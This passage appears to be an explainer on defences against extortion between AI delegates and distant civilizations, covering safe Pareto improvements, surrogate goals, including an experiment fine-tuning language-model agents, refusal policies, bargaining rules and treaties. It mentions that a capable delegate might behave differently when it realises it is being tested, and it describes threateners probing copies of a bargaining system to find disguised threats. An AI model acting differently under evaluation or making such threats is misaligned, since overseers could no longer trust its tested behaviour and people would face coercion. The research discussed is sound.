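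If the principals can only remove moves and change what the delegates value, deciding whether a safe improvement exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The problem becomes easy if the principals can invent new moves and decide what each combination of them leads to. A safe improvement then exists whenever the delegates might reach an outcome that is worse for at least one principal, and better for none, than some other outcome or lottery over outcomes.

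Principals who insist on safety must forgo some bargains that are good for both on average. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, the delegates might always reach one of two equally likely outcomes, each worth 4 to one principal and 0 to the other, with the winner reversed between them. Both principals then get 2 on average, so both would gain on average by agreeing on another outcome that gives them 3 each. But this is not a safe improvement, because whichever principal would have got 4 loses 1.

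A game can also have several safe improvements that favour different principals. In a variant of the Demand Game, the contract could let Aliceland take the desert peacefully whenever both sides demand it. Aliceland would prefer this contract and Bobbesia the original, so they would have to bargain over which to sign. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a principal can avoid this by accepting whichever safe improvement the other proposes, as long as nobody could safely improve on it.

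### Renegotiating after a failed bargain

DiGiovanni and colleagues found a partial solution that requires less generosity. They study principals who are ordinary decision-makers, meaning they assign probabilities to what others will do and choose whatever gives them the best result on average. Each principal submits a computer program that can read the other programs' code before it acts. In the best-known example, a program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and refuses otherwise. Two principals who submit this program will cooperate, and neither would gain by submitting something else.

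Agents that can read each other's code can still clash. In one of the paper's examples, two principals want to meet but prefer different times.

| What the programs choose | Principal 1 gets | Principal 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots, so there is no meeting | 0 | 0 |

Each principal might think that the other will probably submit a program that holds out for its favourite slot but gives way to any program that never yields. Each would then do best to submit a program that never yields. If both do this, they never meet, although each chose sensibly given its beliefs.

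To avoid this, a principal can wrap its program in a second one that renegotiates:

1. It checks whether the other side's program also renegotiates. If not, it does what the original program would have done.
2. If so, it works out what outcome the two original programs would have reached.
3. It proposes a replacement that is no worse for either side.
4. If both programs propose the same replacement, they adopt it. Otherwise they do what the original programs would have done.

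Adding this wrapper can't lower a principal's average payoff, whatever probabilities the principal assigns to the other side's programs, provided it is sure that no one will punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If the other side doesn't renegotiate, or proposes something different, the result is the same as without the wrapper. If the proposals match, the result is at least as good.

The two sides still have to propose the same replacement, which could lead to another dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program list every outcome it would accept, and a fixed rule then picks one from the overlap between the lists. A principal can add some outcomes to its list without weakening its position. These can be found using the Pareto meet minimum, which is each principal's worst payoff among the efficient outcomes, those that can't be improved for one side without harming the other.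 In the scheduling example, the worst efficient outcome for either principal is a meeting at the other's favourite time, which is worth 1. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore 1 for each, the same as they get from Slot 3.

Principal 1 can offer Slot 3 without encouraging Principal 2 to hold out for more, because Slot 3 gives Principal 2 no more than its worst efficient result. If Principal 1 offered something worth 2 to Principal 2, Principal 2 might take its least favourite outcomes off its own list to get it. The programs also have to adapt their lists to each other. A program that always listed Slot 3 might end up with it even when the other side would have accepted Slot 1. With these precautions, each side has reason to accept the Pareto meet minimum, so each gets at least that much. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the guarantee cannot be higher, because two parties may have beliefs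 that prevent them from doing better.

Suppose A can give B anything from 0 to 10 galaxies. A's worst efficient outcome is to lose 10, and B's is to gain nothing. If A refused B's demand, the two programs could replace the suffering with any outcome in which A lost the use of 10 galaxies and B gained nothing. For example, A could leave ten of its galaxies empty forever. This would be wasteful, but nobody would suffer, and both civilizations would do better than if B carried out its threat.

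The guarantee depends on which deals the parties treat as possible. If A could hand over everything it owned, its worst efficient outcome would be ruin, which is much worse than having the threat carried out, and the Pareto meet minimum would no longer protect A. For the guarantee to be useful, A and B would first have to agree on a narrower set of possible deals, which they could also bargain over.

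With renegotiation, A also loses only 10 by refusing instead of 20. Since paying loses it 10 as well, A has no reason to pay. Once A has submitted its program, B still does best to renegotiate, but it would rather have announced beforehand that it never would. DiGiovanni and colleagues study parties that submit their programs at the same time and leave the case where one side moves first to later research. That case matters a great deal for extortion because a threatener gains so much by committing early.

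Their model also assumes that the parties can read each other's code exactly and know each other's payoffs. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that this transparency can be harmful too, because it makes aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive.

### Promises that others can check

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) observe in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that proving a delegate acts on altered goals seems to require seeing in detail how it makes decisions. This is impossible if people with a stake in the outcome make the decisions in their own heads. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore study promises that anyone can check afterwards from what the parties did.

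In a token game, the parties first promise how they will act on each possible result of a game that has no consequences of its own. They then play that game, for instance by writing their moves on paper and revealing them. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also lets the parties pay each other, and illustrates this with the game of Chicken.

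| Result | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the game keeps its structure and the players should play it as before. The extra value comes from a move called Concede. If Player 2 concedes, Player 1 gets 8 and Player 2 gets nothing. Player 2 would never do this on its own, but the players can promise that it will concede after certain tokens and that Player 1 will share the gain. If both players dare, they hold a lottery that ends in a crash 5 times out of 12, so the token game makes the worst outcome less bad but doesn't rule out a crash.

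Token games of this kind can't help A and B, even with payments. If B makes no threat, or if A gives in, no resources go to waste, so nobody can improve either outcome for one side without harming the other. A safe change must therefore leave A's payoffs of 0 and −10 as they are. With those two fixed and the structure of the game unchanged, A's third payoff can't change either, so A still loses 20 whenever it refuses a threat and B carries it out. Surrogate goals avoid this restriction, because A's delegate can regard the spheres as a loss of 20 even though A itself loses nothing.

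Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose another way around it, in which the parties sell an outsider a contract that pays out whenever the token game ends badly. Suppose A and B sell one to civilization C. If B threatens and A refuses in the token game, B creates no suffering. Instead, A gives C 20 galaxies and B gives C one, so each loses as much as if B had carried out the threat. If C believes this will happen one time in ten, the contract is worth 2.1 galaxies to C. If C pays that much and the sellers share it equally, A's average loss falls from 11 to 9.95 and B's average gain rises from 8.9 to 9.95, with no suffering.

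This is safe only if C, which profits from refusals, has no influence over how A and B play. A and B must also make no other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by making a refusal more likely. The price must stay secret until the game is over, so that neither side can infer from it how the other will play. It's hard to see how anyone could ensure these conditions if B had bound itself to its threat long before it heard of C.

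To find out how often safe improvements are available, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine moves per player. Token games with payments produced larger improvements than the earlier methods, and did so substantially more often. Payments also made it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because they allow the players to divide the gains in many ways. We can learn little about extortion from games with random payoffs, however, as A and B's game shows.

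### A surrogate goal for language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They gave AI agents based on language models the surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. Someone who would have threatened to spend $100 on adverts attacking the agent's user could then threaten to burn $100 instead. Carrying out this threat would cost the threatener the same but would not harm the user.

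The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner pay for a listing in its business directory. The company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant in the ordinary version, and to burn the money it would have spent spreading them in the surrogate version. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas, to check that the agent was responding to the content of the threat.

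In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made a surrogate goal pointless, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers changed the instructions until the models' ordinary behaviour was varied enough to test. They then tried four methods:

- **Prompting.** They explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
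- **Fine-tuning.** They trained the model further on examples, so that it would respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to ordinary ones.
- **Detect, translate, respond.** They divided the work into three separate steps.
- **Detect, translate, respond, with a trained translator.** They fine-tuned a model for the translation step.

In the three-step method, the model first decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrites the scenario with the ordinary threat that the threatener would otherwise have made, so "I'll burn $100" becomes "I'll spend $100 on adverts against you". The model then responds to the rewritten scenario in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals. A model that knew the threatener would only burn money might be less willing to give in, which is Kovařík's objection on a small scale. The last step avoids this because the model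 in the fresh conversation doesn't know that the threat is harmless.

The main test compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had given in to the ordinary threat before the change. The researchers squared the difference between the two probabilities in each scenario and averaged the squares over all scenarios. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points. Each probability was estimated from only 20 responses, so two models that each had exactly a 50% chance of giving in would show an average squared difference of 0.025 instead of zero. The researchers corrected for this noise, and the correction can make an estimate slightly negative when the true difference is close to zero.

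They also wrote 1,216 scenarios to test whether the agent would start trying to save money from being burned when nobody was making a threat. In some of these, a bush fire was "threatening" a house full of cash. The last column shows the approximate change in how often the model acted to save the money.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in non-threat scenarios |
|---|---|---|
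| Prompting | Much the worst | Just over 5 percentage points if the model reasoned in writing first, over 10 if not |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Detect, translate, respond (either version) | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method also barely changed how the models responded to ordinary threats, and had little or no effect on general tests of ability. Prompting did worse on both. After a simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus scored much lower on some ability tests, mostly because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores hardly changed. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the three-step method overall, because any question without a surrogate threat goes to the model just as it would without the surrogate goal.

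The fine-tuning result comes from only one model, GPT-3.5, which the researchers trained on 69 scenarios and tested on the other 32. GPT-3.5 also refused to translate threats so often that the three-step method gave usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. All the models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones might follow a simple prompt much better, but they might also be quicker to notice that burning money doesn't hurt the user.

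The experiment had no real threatener. Oesterheld and colleagues say that surrogate goals must be credible to work, but they tested only whether the target would behave as intended, not whether anyone would find the surrogate goal credible. Each scenario also allowed just two responses, giving in or refusing. A business facing negative adverts could run positive ones, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to someone burning money would be. The researchers suggest that a later study could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

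### Civilizations with nothing in common

The assumption that delegates play identical games the same way might hold fairly well between aliens. It requires each delegate to be consistent with itself, but the two don't have to think alike. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's illustration, the delegates' books can give different recommendations as long as they cover the same games. Delegates from species with no common history could therefore satisfy the assumption.

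B would also need evidence that A's delegate was consistent. The language-model experiment suggests that B could get this evidence without understanding any code. If A sent B a copy of the delegate, B could test the copy on many pairs of threats and compare how often it gave in. But a capable delegate might realize that B was testing it and behave differently when galaxies were at stake.

Joint contracts and renegotiation are harder to transfer. A renegotiating program has to recognize that another program renegotiates too, and both must use the same rule for choosing from their overlapping lists. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare agreeing on that rule to agreeing on a programming language, since neither side cares much which one they use. On Earth they might agree quickly, but A and B are 100 million light-years apart, so a single exchange takes 200 million years. They could each guess a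 natural choice, such as a rule based on mathematics that both must know. If their guesses differed, they would be left with their original programs and the executed threat.

The parties would also need to know what is at stake for each other. The theorems for token games and renegotiation assume known payoffs, but B may think that A's loss from the threatened suffering could be anything from 0 to 40 galaxies. The surrogate scenarios in the experiment were easy to construct because burning $100 costs a threatener as much as spending it. Galaxies might serve as a common unit for what B gives up, but no similar unit exists for how much A minds.

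Sauerberg and Oesterheld's contract with an outsider has an advantage at such distances, because astronomers could see galaxies change owners but probably couldn't see suffering inside a computer. C would still have to trust A and B to pay, perhaps hundreds of millions of years after the sale, and A would also have to trust B not to create the suffering.

These obstacles are much smaller for groups from Earth, which could agree on a rule for choosing among deals and a standard design for their delegates before they separated. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends safe improvements to someone who decides which game other people will play. Whether Alice and Bob would be better off playing Chicken or each receiving $5 depends on how they would play Chicken, but some games are better than others no matter how people play them. The founders of several expeditions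 could compare sets of bargaining rules in this way, without predicting which of their descendants would make threats or give in.

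## Refusing threats and outlawing them

Even when a surrogate goal works perfectly, B keeps making threats and A keeps giving up galaxies. A commitment never to yield is meant to stop B from making threats at all.

### The case for never yielding

Suppose B can predict A's answer accurately, perhaps by running a model of A. If B predicts that A will refuse every demand, it leaves A alone, because carrying out a threat would use up a galaxy and gain B nothing. The suffering that would follow if A refused a threat never happens.

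The argument judges A's policy as a whole. Taken alone, the decision to refuse looks bad, because once B has made a binding threat, A loses 10 galaxies by yielding and the equivalent of 20 by refusing. An agent that follows causal decision theory, the standard academic account, chooses the action with the best effects from now on, so it would yield. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it heard of the threat, so it refuses.

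Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, also favours refusal. An agent that follows it treats its decision as the output of a procedure that may run in several places, including inside B's model of A. The same output then determines both what A does and what B expects A to do.

Academic philosophers have been slow to accept functional decision theory. A referee recommended major revisions to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, and the journal rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the referee explains why the theory has struggled to persuade philosophers and says that it is also wrong.

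But an agent can see the value of a commitment without accepting the theory. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit imagined a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and the robber's threats stop working. A causal reasoner could do something similar by handing its bargaining to a system that always refuses threats.

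Causal and functional decision theory give different advice when the threatener has already made its prediction. If B launched its machines long ago with orders based on a model of A, a commitment that A makes today can't change those orders, so a causal reasoner has no reason to make it. A functional reasoner would refuse anyway, because B's model, if accurate, would have predicted the refusal.

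B can use the same reasoning to demand more. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky considers a proposer and a responder playing the ultimatum game for $10. A causal responder takes $1 if that is all it can get. An updateless responder whose reasoning the proposer can examine does best by rejecting anything below $9, and a causal proposer will then offer it $9. When both are updateless, each wants the other to adapt to its policy. Yudkowsky says nobody has derived a formal solution to this case.

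### When refusal pays

In the running example, A loses an average of 11 galaxies per threat if it yields nine times in ten, and 20 if it always refuses. Always refusing therefore reduces A's losses only if it cuts the number of threats below 55% (11/20) of what it was. The table assumes A would face 100 threats if it kept yielding to nine in ten. It would then lose 1,100 galaxies, and the threats would lead to ten galaxies of suffering.

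| Threats that remain once A always refuses | A's total loss | Galaxies filled with suffering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 200 | 10 |
| 30 | 600 | 30 |
| 55 | 1,100 | 55 |
| 80 | 1,600 | 80 |

The last column gives a much stricter test. A refuses every remaining threat and B carries them all out, so suffering falls only if refusal removes more than 90% of threats. If 30 remain, A is better off by its own values because it keeps 900 galaxies, but there is three times as much suffering as before. Someone who gives strict priority to preventing suffering should therefore be more hesitant about refusal than A is, unless B would use the 900 galaxies in ways that cause a lot of suffering.

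The 55% figure also depends on how large the threatened loss is. If A would otherwise yield to a share y of threats, and each demand is a fraction r of the threatened loss, refusal breaks even when the share of threats that remain is

1 − y(1 − r).

With y at 0.9 and r at one half, this is 55%. If B threatened suffering ten times as bad as meeting its demand, the break-even share would be 19%. A target that already refuses most threats has less to lose by refusing the rest. If A yielded to only one in five threats and r were one half, refusing them all would be better if it cut the number of threats by more than 10%.

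### How refusal can fail to deter

A's commitment to refuse deters B only if B believes it. Suppose B thinks A would yield nine times in ten if the commitment were fake. B needs only a one-in-eleven chance of success to profit from a threat, so it will make one unless it is about 90% sure that the commitment is real. If carrying out the threat used a tenth of a galaxy instead of a whole one, B would have to be about 99% sure. Refusal therefore deters least when suffering takes few resources to create.

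Some threateners will have bound themselves before they hear of A's policy. In the earlier commitment race, the civilizations that bound themselves to refuse did better than if they had always yielded, but their refusals led to 32 galaxies of suffering.

DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that updateless reasoning doesn't remove this problem. It can help agents avoid crude commitments that overlook obvious contingencies, but each side still gains by making its decision depend less on the other's. The target refuses no matter what the threatener has committed to, and the threatener carries out its threats no matter what the target has committed to. DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but thinks the usual arguments for this are overconfident.

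*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that agents need not hurry to make commitments. On this view, an agent only has to decide before it reads and verifies other agents' commitments, and before it has used so much computation on the decision that the others can no longer simulate it. Neither deadline is close, so a superintelligent agent could think carefully first.

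This is reassuring for civilizations that won't meet for hundreds of millions of years, since they have plenty of time to think. But two agents who have thought carefully can still settle on incompatible policies, and a civilization's founders may have made binding commitments before they understood the danger.

To refuse threats, A also needs a definition of a threat, and B can look for gaps in it. For example, B could claim that the suffering is part of research that it would stop for a fee. If A's definition misses such cases, A will pay B for creating the suffering. If the definition is too broad, A will turn down real chances to reduce suffering that B would have caused anyway. If B could run copies of A's bargaining system, it might test thousands of proposals until it found one that the system didn't recognize as a threat.

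Spite makes threats harder to deter. If B enjoyed A's loss so much that carrying out a threat was in effect a loss of only half a galaxy, B would make the threat unless it was about 95% sure that A was committed to refusing.

B may also punish A for committing to refuse. If all of B's neighbours adopted A's policy, B would no longer gain from threatening them, so it might create suffering to deter the others from refusing. Each punishment would use up one galaxy, but B would gain 10 if it persuaded a single neighbour to keep giving in. Baumann calls defences that carry this risk "threatener-hostile", though he thinks firm commitments to refuse might still prove valuable.

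### Yielding some of the time

A target can also sometimes accept a bad deal, but rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by proposing it. Yudkowsky suggests this for the ultimatum game. A responder who thinks $5 each is fair but is offered $4 could accept with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer, who keeps $6 if the responder accepts, then gets just under $5 on average, which is less than an even split would have given it. The two still make a deal most of the time.

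Yudkowsky proposes accepting an offer of q dollars with probability (5/(10 − q))<sup>1.01</sup>. The exponent makes the proposer's average payoff fall slightly as its offers get worse. The last two columns come from experiments with human players that Yudkowsky cites.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance under the rule | Proposer's average under the rule | Chance that people accept | Proposer's average against people |
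|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | 20% | $1.80 |

People punish low offers much more than they need to. Yudkowsky suggests this may make sense when some players accept almost anything, because a proposer who might be facing one of them is tempted to offer little. People are also far more willing to accept $2 when they know the experimenter didn't let the proposer offer more, so they seem to respond to the proposer's choice as well as the amount.

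The rule is lenient to allow for honest disagreement. *Ultimatum Game* notes that two agents who differed by a cent about what was fair would get nothing if each rejected any offer below its own standard. *Probabilistic Negotiation* likewise treats a low offer as a possible mistake that doesn't call for full retaliation. Deals become rarer as opinions diverge, however. If each side thought it deserved $6 and offered $4, they would reach a deal about two times in three, but if each thought it deserved $9, they would agree about one time in nine.

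Applied to extortion, the same principle means that A refuses almost every time. A thinks B deserves nothing for its threat, so A must yield rarely enough that B gains nothing on average. B gets 10 if A yields and loses 1 if A refuses, so A can yield just under one time in eleven. B would then carry out about ten of every eleven threats it made, and A would lose about 19 per threat, compared with 20 if it always refused.

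If B lost 100 galaxies by carrying out the threat instead of 1, A could yield ten times in eleven and still deter B, because a small risk of refusal would be enough. A can therefore yield more often when carrying out the threat would be ruinous for both sides. Threats to create suffering are dangerous because the threatener loses so little by carrying them out.

### Bargaining rules that give threats no weight

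A and B might also agree on a rule for dividing things under which the power to create suffering gives neither of them an advantage. The best-known older rules reward that power. In 1953, Nash extended his bargaining rule to cases where each party first commits to what it will do if they fail to agree. The parties then split the gains from agreement, compared with the outcome of those commitments. Under this rule, B would commit to creating suffering, and A would give B 9.5 galaxies to avoid it.

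The computer scientist Adam Kalai and the game theorist Ehud Kalai later proposed the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, for games in which the players can pay each other. The players split equally the largest total they could achieve together, and then one pays the other half the margin by which it would lose a contest in which each tries to finish as far ahead of the other as possible. The largest total for A and B is 0. In the contest, B creates suffering and finishes 19 ahead (−1 against −20), so A again gives it 9.5. *Unifying Bargaining*, a series of posts on bargaining theory, presents this value, Nash's rule and another standard solution as forms of the same idea. Under all such rules, B gains half a galaxy for every extra galaxy's worth of harm it learns to do to A.

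The ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value was meant to avoid this. The reading list in *values handshakes* attributes it to a writer called Diffractor in September 2022. In the simplest case, only B can act and A can only pay. A pays B just enough to leave B as well off as it would have been if it had ignored A and done what suited it best. B would never create suffering for its own sake, so A pays nothing.

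| What B can do | What A gives B under Nash's 1953 rule or the CoCo value | What A gives B under ROSE |
|---|---|---|
| Create suffering that A minds as much as losing 20 galaxies, at a loss of 1 to B | 9.5 | 0 |
| Create suffering that A minds as much as losing 40, at a loss of 1 to B | 19.5 | 0 |
| Run simulations that are worth 1 to B and as bad as losing 20 for A | 10.5 | 1 |
| Build a machine that creates suffering (a loss of 20 to A and 1 to B) unless A hands over 10 galaxies | 9.5 | 5 |

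In the third row, B has its own reason to cause the suffering, so A has to compensate it for stopping. Under ROSE, this compensation equals what the simulations are worth to B, however much A hates them. So A can use the rule without classifying each proposal as a threat or a trade, although it still has to know what B would actually gain from the simulations.

A simpler rule would take whatever B most wants to do as the disagreement outcome and then split the gains from agreement equally. But then a tiny change in B's preferences could greatly change the result. If running the simulations left B worse off by a thousandth of a galaxy, B wouldn't run them and A would give B nothing. If it left B better off by the same amount, A would have to give B about 10 galaxies. B would then have a strong reason to acquire a slight taste for things that A hates. Under ROSE, A would give B a thousandth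 of a galaxy in the second case.

The last row shows the rule's main weakness. As with any threat in the sense used here, the machine's effect depends on A's answer. The full version of ROSE averages the results of two imagined games, one in which A moves first and one in which B does. If B moves first, it builds the machine and A hands over 10 galaxies. If A moves first, it keeps its galaxies and B does nothing, since that suits it best. B gets the average, 5 galaxies. Under ROSE, B gains nothing just by owning the means of creating suffering, but it can still gain by making their use conditional on A's answer. It gets half of what it demands as long as A minds the suffering more than losing the galaxies. Diffractor acknowledged this problem and left open whether a better rule exists.

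ROSE can also give honest sellers too little. Suppose a baker has a loaf that he will otherwise throw away, and a customer can only buy it or not. Under ROSE she needs to pay him only a cent, because the loaf is worth nothing to him unsold, even if the ingredients cost him a dollar. To avoid this, they would have to agree on the price before he baked it. Civilizations that prepared something valuable for a distant partner would face the same problem on a much larger scale.

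### Who sets the fair point

Yudkowsky's rule requires A to have a view of what B deserves. If A thought B deserved 5 galaxies for its machine, as ROSE implies, B could get 5 by building one. If A thinks B deserves nothing and B thinks it deserves 9.5, B's threats will almost always fail. DiGiovanni doubts that AI systems will adopt bargaining procedures similar enough to make their demands compatible, and two civilizations have no authority over them to tell them which procedure is right.

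Yudkowsky hopes fairness will become a natural meeting point. Under his rule, an agent gains nothing by claiming a larger fair share than others think it deserves, and loses by claiming a smaller one. This gives everyone a reason to report their honest opinion, but honest opinions can still differ. In the ultimatum game the players are alike, so an even split is the obvious answer, but A and B differ in size, age and values, and have no settled baseline for the empty space both could reach.

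ROSE sometimes also gives several answers when the parties have nothing that can serve as money. They would then have to bargain over which answer to use. Each round of bargaining could narrow the range of outcomes, but no one has proved that it would, and civilizations 100 million light-years apart don't have time for many rounds.

Some inefficiency may be unavoidable. Yudkowsky reports that Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can always be efficient and also give agents no incentive to lie about what they want. Yudkowsky's rule gives up a little efficiency to encourage honesty, so some deals fail. When a deal is meant to avert a threat, its failure can mean suffering across galaxies rather than just a missed trade.

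A also needs to know whether someone designed the harm it faces. Yudkowsky considers a person splitting $10 with a robot that rejects anything below $9. He argues that if somebody designed the robot that way, the person should offer it $9 no more than 55% of the time, but that people shouldn't refuse a field's harvest because the field yields an unfair amount. If agents gave in to anything that behaved mechanically, threateners would disguise their threats as machines. From a great distance, A might be unable to tell whether a machine that creates suffering on a fixed schedule is left over from an accident or is a threat that B built to look that way.

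### Treaties and joint punishment

If many civilizations dislike suffering, they could agree to punish anyone who threatens to create it. B gains 8.9 galaxies on average by threatening a target that yields nine times in ten, so a penalty of more than 8.9 galaxies for every threat would deter it. If they punished only the one threat in ten that is carried out, the penalty would have to exceed 89 galaxies. A ban should therefore cover making threats as well as carrying them out. Successful extortion may even be easier for outsiders to detect than an executed threat, because they could see galaxies changing hands.

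Enforcement would be difficult, because distance and strong defences would protect B as well as its targets. The allies could more easily withhold trade and information, but this would deter B only if it valued what it lost enough. Each ally would also prefer the others to bear the losses from enforcement. The allies must not punish B by causing suffering, since the treaty is meant to prevent suffering.

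Another kind of treaty would forbid members to give in to threats. If no member could transfer galaxies without the consent of all the others, a threatener would have to coerce the whole alliance to get anything from one of them. This resembles Schelling's idea of confining a kidnapping victim's relatives so that they cannot pay a ransom. The treaty makes refusal more credible, but it has the same break-even conditions as refusal by a single civilization. If threats continue, some that members would have given in to will be carried out instead.

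Forethought finds it unclear whether any legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone, so replacing anarchy with law might not remove the danger. The running example shows why acceptance is hard to get. If B expects to make 100 threats, a ban would deprive it of 890 galaxies and save its targets the equivalent of 1,100. B has no reason to sign without compensation. The targets could give it something worth between 890 and 1,100 galaxies, and both sides would gain. But this would reward B for being dangerous and show other civilizations that making threats gets them better terms for joining the treaty.

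A ban might not last even if everyone signed. Members that grew stronger could demand to renegotiate it, and the expansion of the universe would eventually put some of them beyond the others' reach. A body strong enough to stop every threat could also misuse its power. Forethought warns that under majority rule, the majority could prohibit things it doesn't value but a minority values highly. Compassionate civilizations might be that minority, and a law they supported as protection against threats could limit what they were allowed to do with their own galaxies.

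### Preparing before contact

Rules are much easier to agree on while the parties are close together. Before groups from Earth leave for different stars, they could fix a baseline for unclaimed space, choose a common standard of fairness and prohibit machines designed to create suffering. Agreeing on fairness early matters because the 5/6 rule wastes little when opinions about fairness are similar but a great deal when they differ widely. The groups could also give every expedition the same definition of a threat, so that their colonies would agree on which proposals count as extortion.

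Nobody can foresee what such rules would do over millions of years. The Center on Long-Term Risk responds to this uncertainty by looking for persistent states, which are conditions the world would stay in for a very long time once it entered them. People today may be able to predict which of these states they are moving towards, even if they can't predict the details. AI systems that lock in their goals or a founding agreement that every expedition carries with it could create a persistent state.

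The Center favours research on AI designs that are less prone to destructive conflict. It also favours some work on decision theory, better security within AI laboratories and coordination between them. It prefers these narrow measures partly because broad ones affect many things at once and could backfire. However, it also sees value in norms against risking large-scale suffering and in political institutions that encourage compromise.

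To make refusal less likely to fail, developers could avoid training methods that reward a system for outperforming its rivals, since these may produce spite. They could also test whether a system distinguishes threats from offers and warnings, including when someone tries to disguise one as another. The language-model experiment on surrogate goals already included a step where a model had to detect threats, but the scenarios were simple and nobody was trying to deceive it.

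It is less clear that developers should build in a rule of never yielding to threats. A rule written before anyone understood the problem could clash with another system's equally rigid rule, and it would be hard to change once the system controlled large resources. Developers could instead leave the bargaining policy to later systems that know more, and make sure early ones don't bind themselves in haste. However, a system that hasn't settled its policy is easier to exploit in the meantime.

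### Combining refusal with a surrogate goal

The table compares the defences using 100 threats that A would face without any defence. In the rows where some threats remain despite refusal, the assumed number is 30. In the last row, 20 of the 30 are aimed at the surrogate goal, here the platinum spheres.

| A's defence | A's total loss | Galaxies filled with suffering | Galaxies that B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
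| None (A yields nine times in ten) | 1,100 | 10 | 900 |
| A surrogate goal that works | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Refusal, with 30 threats remaining | 600 | 30 | 0 |
| Refusal, with no threats remaining | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal and a surrogate goal, with 30 threats remaining | 200 | 10 | 0 |

By A's values, refusal beats a working surrogate goal if it leaves fewer than 45 threats. If only suffering counts, the surrogate goal is better unless refusal stops every threat or B causes suffering with the galaxies it receives. In the table, failed deterrence fills 30 galaxies with suffering, and B would only have to fill a thirtieth of its 900 galaxies with equally intense suffering to match that.

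Baumann suggests introducing a surrogate goal before measures hostile to threateners, such as refusal. If B then wanted to punish A for refusing, it could direct the punishment at the spheres. If A began refusing first, B would punish A before A cared about the spheres, and would do so by causing suffering.

A must also not refuse threats to make spheres more often than threats of suffering, or B would go back to threatening suffering. Combining refusal with a surrogate goal works only on threateners that believe A has the surrogate goal but still hope A will yield. There may be few of these, because A would probably prove the goal and the refusal in the same way, and a threatener that doubted the refusal might doubt the goal too.
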